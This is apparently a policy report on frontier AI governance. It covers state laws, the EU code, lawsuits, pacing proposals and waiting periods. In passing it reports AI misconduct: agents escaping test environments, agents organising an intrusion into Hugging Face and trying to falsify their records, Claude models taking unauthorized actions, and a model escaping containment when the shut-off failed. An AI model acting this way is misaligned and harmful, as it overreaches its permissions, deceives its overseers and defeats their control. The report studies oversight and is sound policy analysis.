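The lack of a measure of danger is the hardest of these gaps to close. Responsible Care set no targets, but King and Lenox could still detect its failure because the law required plants to report their emissions every year. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The scores that Wang and colleagues gave AI companies are closer to grading chemical firms on what they said about themselves than on their emissions. Developers could at least report every case in which a model escapes its test environment, but the count would still be a poor measure of the chance of a catastrophe.

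Frontier AI does have the advantage of involving few companies. Six signed the September accord, compared with 26 nuclear utilities and about 160 members of Responsible Care in 1996. In a small group, each company can more easily see what the others are doing, and bad behaviour is harder to hide. But developers outside the group can still add to the danger.

Competition is a bigger difference between nuclear power and AI. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility lost little by showing a neighbour how its plant worked. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic for two weeks would learn things very valuable to OpenAI. Neutral evaluators avoid this problem, but they lack the other companies' power to embarrass a chief executive. Antitrust law can also limit how far competitors can punish each other.

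AI developers only partly share a reputation, because one developer's accident can benefit its rivals. A household could not easily switch its electricity supplier after Three Mile Island, but a company that loses faith in one AI model can move to another within days. A large enough disaster would still hurt every developer. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or think unsafe, and AI now seems to be one. But distrust can also lead an industry to improve its publicity instead of its safety. King and Lenox make this point about chemical firms, which had a greater need to protect their reputation than to protect the air.

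AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. The nuclear institute could inspect a site every two years because the reactor's design would change little between visits. An AI developer may release several new models in that time. The institute also needed years to build its authority. The industry didn't fully accept the institute's power until 1988, nine years after the utilities founded it, when the executives at Peach Bottom lost their jobs. An AI institute that started today and took as long would reach that point in 2035.

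## Laws that turn promises into duties

The nuclear institute had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant. No American law on frontier AI gives a regulator comparable power, but a developer that breaks a safety promise can now face fines as well as embarrassment. Three states have passed laws that make large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union lets companies use a voluntary code to show that they comply with its AI law. Courts can also act when a company misleads people about its precautions or when its models cause damage.

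### Three states with nearly the same law

California passed the first such law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, includes the legislature's reasons for acting: the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them told the public enough. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

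The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of California's wording. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They concern catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The definition does not cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time.

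| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
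| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |

The laws list the subjects a framework must discuss but leave nearly all of its content to the company. For example, the framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. One developer might write that it consults experts where appropriate, while another might promise six weeks of outside testing before every release. Both statements describe an approach, but the attorney general could sue only the second developer for releasing a model after five weeks of testing.

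So the laws give companies a reason to promise less. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic changed its strictest standards from promises to recommendations. It said the main reason was its rivals' behaviour, not the law, but legal caution might well have led to the same change.

A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let a company drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 9 March and publish the change and its justification on 31 March. None of the three laws requires a developer to hold back a dangerous model unless the developer has promised to do so in its own framework.

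The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also become outdated, because it measures the computing power used in training rather than what the model can do. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only about a ninth as many in two years, and the law would not cover a new model that is just as dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

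### What legislators gave up and what Illinois put back

These laws are weaker than their sponsors first wanted. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces SB 53 to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the final amendments, legislators then cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also stopped requiring developers to publish their risk assessments of models used internally, which now go to a state office in confidence. The final law requires no outside audits, although an earlier draft, which the committee described in July 2025, would have required them annually from 2030.

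New York's law changed in a similar way. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original version allowed fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. Unlike a pledge, a law does not need the consent of the companies it covers, but they can still influence legislators and governors.

Illinois restored the audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and met the law's other publication duties. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and must report any material deviations. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with appropriate redactions. The September 2026 accord contains none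 of these conditions.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is strict enough. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that qualified auditors will be scarce at first.

The state laws also protect some employees who report dangers. California bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger created by the company or a breach of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act, but not to an outside evaluator. An engineer who takes a concern to METR may therefore get no protection from this part of the law, even if the company has invited METR in. Legislators could fix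 this by also covering reports to evaluators.

### From a promise to report to a fine

Incident reporting is an example of a promise that became a duty. In 2023 the companies promised the White House that they would share information about risks, but the pledge included no deadline or office for reports. SB 53 sets a deadline and requires developers to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must give the date of any critical safety incident, why it qualifies, what happened and whether it involved internal use. If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million.

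The states' different deadlines can matter. If OpenAI had recognised the Hugging Face attack for what it was on 12 July 2026, California's rule would have allowed it until 27 July to report the incident. New York's rule, had it been in force, would have required a report by 15 July. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Most kinds of critical incident under the law involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody suggests that the break-in caused any of these. The other kind involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but it counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows that the risk of catastrophe is materially higher. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a test meant to draw out dangerous behaviour. The state could reply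 that the test was for hacking, not deception, and that some agents tried out ways of falsifying their records. A broader definition, covering any case where a model enters an outsider's system without permission, would avoid this argument and be easy to apply.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer would lose $20 million in business by admitting an incident, and thinks the state has a one-in-four chance of discovering a cover-up. With a $1 million fine, hiding the incident would cost the developer $250,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $80 million for reporting the incident to be cheaper than hiding it.

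Confidentiality reduces this problem, because a company will lose few customers over a report that only the government sees. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but this means outsiders learn little from them. California will publish anonymised totals from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, but these will reveal much less than the plant-by-plant figures that researchers used to judge Responsible Care.

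### Europe's voluntary code

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties are too general for an engineer to follow directly, so the Act calls for a code of practice that sets out the details. Independent experts drafted the code with advice from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

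Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while companies that refuse must satisfy the Commission by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

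The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than in California.

The code's reporting rules also cover more than California's. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, rights or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits this list much better than California's definition. However, the Act exempts some research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that the law doesn't cover an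 attack by an internal model during a test.

This arrangement keeps some of the flexibility of a pledge, since experts can revise the code more easily than legislators can amend the Act. It also gives a company a reason to sign that no American pledge offers. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have used the same code, letting a developer with a similar safety protocol meet the state's requirement by agreeing to be bound by the European safety rules.

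### What courts can do

Courts can enforce some promises without an AI-specific law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance rules, which protect rights a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

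This gap is the most striking number in the case, but the state still has to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading. Leaving out minor incidents isn't misleading in itself, but describing testing as secure while knowing of dozens of failures may be. Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the detailed reports it has published since the attack.

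Bonta also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If many of the 80 incidents came before July, they would support this claim. OpenAI could still argue that nobody expected hundreds of supposedly isolated agents to organise an attack together.

The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, so how the court counts violations could matter more than the fine for each one. The total would be about $265,000 if each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents were one violation, but $5 billion if misleading a million customers counted as a million violations. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework, so the older laws could have a much greater effect.

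Other states are trying similar methods. In June the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports the allegation that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

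A company can also make a binding promise directly to a state. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarises a Politico report that Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 only after it signed an agreement with security commitments, including one to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. A state can get terms like these only when a company needs its permission.

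The class action over the attack is instead about whether OpenAI owes money to people it harmed. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that OpenAI was careless and that they lost something as a result. Proving a loss may be difficult, since Hugging Face found that the intruders reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

Lawsuits based on public promises could also make companies more secretive, because the more a developer publishes about its precautions, the more statements lawyers can challenge. The state laws partly solve this by requiring companies to publish some information, and by excusing false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

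### An industry body with legal powers

The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would fall between a pledge and a government regulator. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and it can examine a firm's records, fine the firm or expel it. Federal law gives the authority its powers and requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules.

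Without this legal support, an AI body would be another voluntary group, and a developer that disliked a test result could leave and release its model anyway. If Congress made membership a condition of selling frontier models, expulsion would be a serious punishment, and the body could still hire specialists at industry salaries and update its tests every few months. It could also set one standard for all its members, which the September accord lacks.

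The biggest danger is that a few large members would write rules to suit themselves. Stockbroking has thousands of firms, so no single firm dominates the regulator, but an AI body might depend on five or six companies for most of its money and expertise. Those companies could approve weak tests, or expensive ones that keep new competitors out. Requiring a government agency's approval for the rules could limit both problems, if the agency employed enough people who understood the rules.

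### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft required audits twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

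A Senate draft in September went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The usual argument for a single national law is that companies cannot cope with 50 different ones. This argument is more convincing for AI laws in general, which cover many other subjects, than for the three state laws on frontier AI. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, but *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) finds that the three frontier laws follow a common model. The statutes support this view. Their definitions are almost identical, and a company that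 reports every incident within 72 hours will meet the ordinary deadline in all three states.

A better argument is that state officials would struggle to judge a model's ability to build weapons or attack foreign networks, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Each state's law partly allows for this by letting officials accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, though in Illinois the federal rule must also require audits.

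The effect of overriding state laws on safety depends on what replaces them. The Senate draft would give the government a power that no state has, and the House draft would require more frequent audits than Illinois does. By contrast, the White House order on state AI laws that IAPP describes relied on lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, which could remove state rules without replacing them. Three years is also a long time to stop states from acting. A ban that began three years before the House draft would have started when GPT-4 was the leading model and ended after Mythos appeared.

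### The case against binding rules

The evidence so far suggests that complying with the present laws costs large developers little, though opponents of binding rules worry about the expense. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only "modest adjustments" for Illinois before the audits begin. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which also suggests that the law requires little they were not already doing or willing to do.

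Large companies might support regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.02% for one that earns $25 billion. The revenue threshold protects start-ups from the most expensive duties, but California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might one day create catastrophic risks too, and that it might then need another law.

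Disclosure can also expose trade secrets. xAI sued over a separate California law that covers training data, calling its rules a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The frontier laws let developers redact trade secrets and security details, but developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

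Laws are slower than pledges. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes its signing in December and its final amendment in March 2026. The act takes effect 18 months after it first passed. New York has partly addressed this slowness by creating an office that can issue rules and consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

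Finally, a strict law might drive developers abroad. To escape New York's law, a company would have to give up its New York customers as well as move its research staff, because the law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. OpenAI and Anthropic have not left California since SB 53 took effect, but this is weak evidence that developers would stay under a stricter law, because SB 53 burdens them so little. A rule that let officials block a release for six months would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

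The problem is more serious with foreign developers that publish their weights, because California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or customers in the state.

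## Slowing development by choice or by agreement

American laws on frontier AI require companies to describe their precautions, but none limits how fast a company may build stronger models. Every slowdown in training so far has been a company's own decision. Many people in the industry now want a slowdown shared by all the leading developers. They usually call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping.

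### What an outsider would have to check

Companies are likely to keep to a shared slowdown only if each can confirm that the others are doing the same. How hard this is to confirm depends on what the agreement limits. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under several rules, most of them from the AI Futures Project.

| Kind of limit | Example | What an outsider must observe |
|---|---|---|
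| Pause | Nobody improves frontier models for a year | That no computing power goes to training or improving models |
| Delay before one step | Nobody uses a new model for AI research for 60 days | When the company finished the model, and what staff then did with it |
| Cap on risk | Each company may run at most a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |
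| Limit on compute use | At least 70% of computing power serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | What the company's chips are doing |

A complete pause is the simplest form of slowdown to check, because any large training run breaks it. But many people would want safety research to continue, and inspectors would then have to distinguish it from work on stronger models. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as either. A limit on compute use has the same weakness, since a company can relabel other research as safety work. Requiring companies to publish their safety work would help outsiders spot false labels.

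A cap on risk targets the danger directly, but nobody can measure the risk. Two competent assessors might put a company's monthly risk at 0.3% and 3%, and no record would show which was right.

Anyone can see when a company releases a model, so a delayed release is easy to confirm, but internal use is much harder to see. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. Staff could then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps ten at first and eventually 90. Changing the weights changes the hash, so the company could not pass off a newer model as an older one. The hash does not reveal whether an engineer used the model early, so the auditor would also need the company's usage records.

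Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as choosing among ten equally likely words. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the limit. For instance, a model that never used the letter "Z" could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. The three researchers would use the limit only alongside other measures.

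### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading developer stopped, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, who organised it, said that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but that no company could pause alone.

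In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On 28 July, 1,134 employees signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter eventually gathered 1,386 signatures.

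Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories are asking governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. People who disagreed about when to slow down could therefore all sign, but governments could also do everything the letter proposes without delaying any model. One signatory, the researcher Shengjia Zhao, added that pacing works only if countries do it together and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

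*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared the letter with three others from that autumn. All four called for independent oversight, but relatively few people had signed more than one. The employees' letter focused the most on competition. A letter signed mainly by academics and civil society groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America focused more on inequality and human rights, which a slowdown would not address by itself.

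In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to slow down immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that work on preventing risks could no longer keep up with the models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

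Amodei's second essay, in November, made the proposal more concrete, mainly by adding a legal waiting period. A company that finished a model much more capable than earlier ones could not use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The company could still test the model, sell it or use it for safety research during the wait. The aim is to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a stronger successor that no person has had time to understand. Amodei would also let the government block releases, and even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

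### What the companies stopped and what they continued

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their work in 2026, but neither has stopped developing frontier models.

| Company and period | What stopped | Reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about two weeks in August | Some frontier training | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical for hacking | Other model work |
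| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Higher-risk training of unreleased models, and some hacking tests | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Work on weaker models |
| Anthropic, at least six weeks from November to January | Pretraining of its next model | To improve alignment and protect the weights | Smaller-scale research |
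| Anthropic, from November with no fixed end | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse need to improve | Internal use |
| Anthropic, 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | Using that model for research on stronger ones | To try out a waiting period | The same research with older models |

OpenAI began by holding back some work on Astra on 7 August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. The wider pause followed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons.

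On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after the incidents it reported in July. Only days earlier, it had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of this training had resumed by the time of the disclosure. Rivals would need to learn of such a pause much sooner to match it.

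Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet certain security standards before its members could return to their old jobs. This is a better way to end a pause than setting a date in advance, because each team has to keep working until it meets the standards.

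OpenAI's September pause began after a model got out of a restricted training environment and the company's emergency shut-off failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November OpenAI was running its frontier training without live internet access and could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could test both repairs. The effect of Anthropic's winter delay is harder to judge because the company has not published a standard that its alignment and security must meet before training starts.

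Anthropic states that no incident prompted the winter delay. Readers of the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another model and would have spent those weeks refining it anyway. Another replied that a fake delay would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. The six METR staff working inside Anthropic may be able to settle the question.

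### Why six weeks may count for only two or three days

The AI Futures Project put Anthropic's training delay into its computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

The result depends on the assumption that Anthropic's other research continues. The company can still run experiments, look for better training methods and use its existing models to write code. When pretraining begins, the new model can benefit from what the researchers learned in the meantime.

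Rough arithmetic shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's findings to estimate that progress at Anthropic was already about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose the delayed model would have raised this to 1.8. Over 42 days without it, the company would lose 4.2 days of research at the unassisted speed, which it could make up in 2.3 days at 1.8 times that speed. This illustration is not the group's own calculation, but it gives a similar answer.

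The delay would matter more if further progress depended on this particular model. If researchers could do nothing useful until they had it, they would lose the full six weeks. The delay would also matter more if Anthropic had stopped its other capabilities research or left the computers idle.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both he and the forecast can be right. A company with a three-month lead gives up half of it by delaying a launch six weeks, even if the delay hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous model. The forecast also leaves out the purpose of the delay. If better security prevents a foreign government from stealing the finished model, the six weeks will have been worth far more than two or three days.

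Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to each new AI model. The table gives estimates from Lifland's group and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used that group's model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
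|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

During the wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a two-month-old model makes their work 10% slower than the newest one would, a year's research takes about 41 days longer. It takes longer still if each new model improves on the last by more.

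These estimates are uncertain, and they are generous about what the rule would cover. Lifland assumes that a 60–90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid Amodei's rule by making many small upgrades. The proposal by annawang closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so a series of small upgrades eventually triggers a new waiting period.

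Even on these assumptions, Gould and Bostock conclude that the wait would not add the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Lifland still welcomes Anthropic's 14-day experiment, partly because it gives the company practice. If the rule disrupts safety work or is easy to evade, Anthropic can find that out before a legislature copies it.

### The case for a halt

People who want to stop AI development consider a few months far too short. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused and was clearly determined to race, he would restart, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

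The mathematician Olle Häggström also wants a full stop. He compares developers to drivers in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) likens Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The argument for stopping is strong if the next few models could do irreversible harm and nobody can tell in advance which one will.

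Amodei replies that a halt would deprive people of great benefits, that careful developers can make AI safe, and that authoritarian states might get ahead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped alone. After that, the leader would have to restart, persuade the rival to stop, or fall behind.

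A halt also allows unused improvements to build up. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that paused for a year could then train much larger models. Supporters of a halt can answer that an agreement should also control how quickly companies use this extra power once the pause ends.

### The case for slowing down together

Pachocki of OpenAI doubts that any developer can "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But he and Amodei want companies to move forward together under shared limits rather than have one stop alone.

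A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains the reasoning with numbers. Suppose Anthropic sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the most powerful AI first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Dropping out would then lower the chance of a good outcome by Anthropic's own estimate. But if a shared slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, Anthropic should ask for one and keep building until it gets it.

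But OpenAI can make the same calculation with the names reversed. If every company trusts itself more than its rivals, all will keep going, and most must be wrong about being the safest. An 80% chance of success also leaves a 20% chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that good practice can make the danger very small but does not really argue for it.

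The best reply is that a serious halt would need much of the same oversight, because inspectors would still have to see what companies train and how they use their models. If embedded evaluators and waiting periods work, governments could later lengthen the waits without designing a new system in an emergency.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The timing of an earlier appeal gives outsiders some reason for suspicion. Anthropic urged the leading developers to slow down or pause in June, days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a value of nearly $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier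 Model R&D?* (2026). Mandatory testing and permanent inspectors would also burden small developers most, as other compliance costs do.

But the waiting period would mostly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, while those behind could freely use their existing models to catch up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes shielding companies from lawsuits just because they complied with the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. The plan's details carry a greater risk of regulatory capture, especially if the largest developers get to define a "frontier" model or choose who may test one. Legislators could fix those details without dropping the plan.

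### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to set the pace at which AI changes the world, and they see a "growing chasm" between models' abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on more open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions and to make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, which they call the most neglected defence.

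Resilience has a major advantage over a slowdown because it works no matter who built the model. A hospital that has fixed the security flaws in its software is safer from criminals whether they use Claude or a Chinese open-weight model. An American waiting period would not affect criminals using the Chinese model.

People who want to slow down can reply that repairs take time, and that a hospital cannot fix everything in the week after a model learns to find new flaws. Slower development would give it longer. Resilience also helps least against loss of control, because an AI system working against people could look for whatever they had failed to protect. But a slowdown does little good unless hospitals and power companies use the extra months to repair their systems.

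### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but not a shared limit on the pace of AI development. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America,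 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

According to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026), Trump has said he does not mind guardrails as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China. Limits that bind both countries equally could meet that condition. A channel for reporting AI incidents could help the two governments build trust and let one warn the other about a model that had escaped. But it would not show either government what the other was training, and neither could safely agree to slow down without knowing that.
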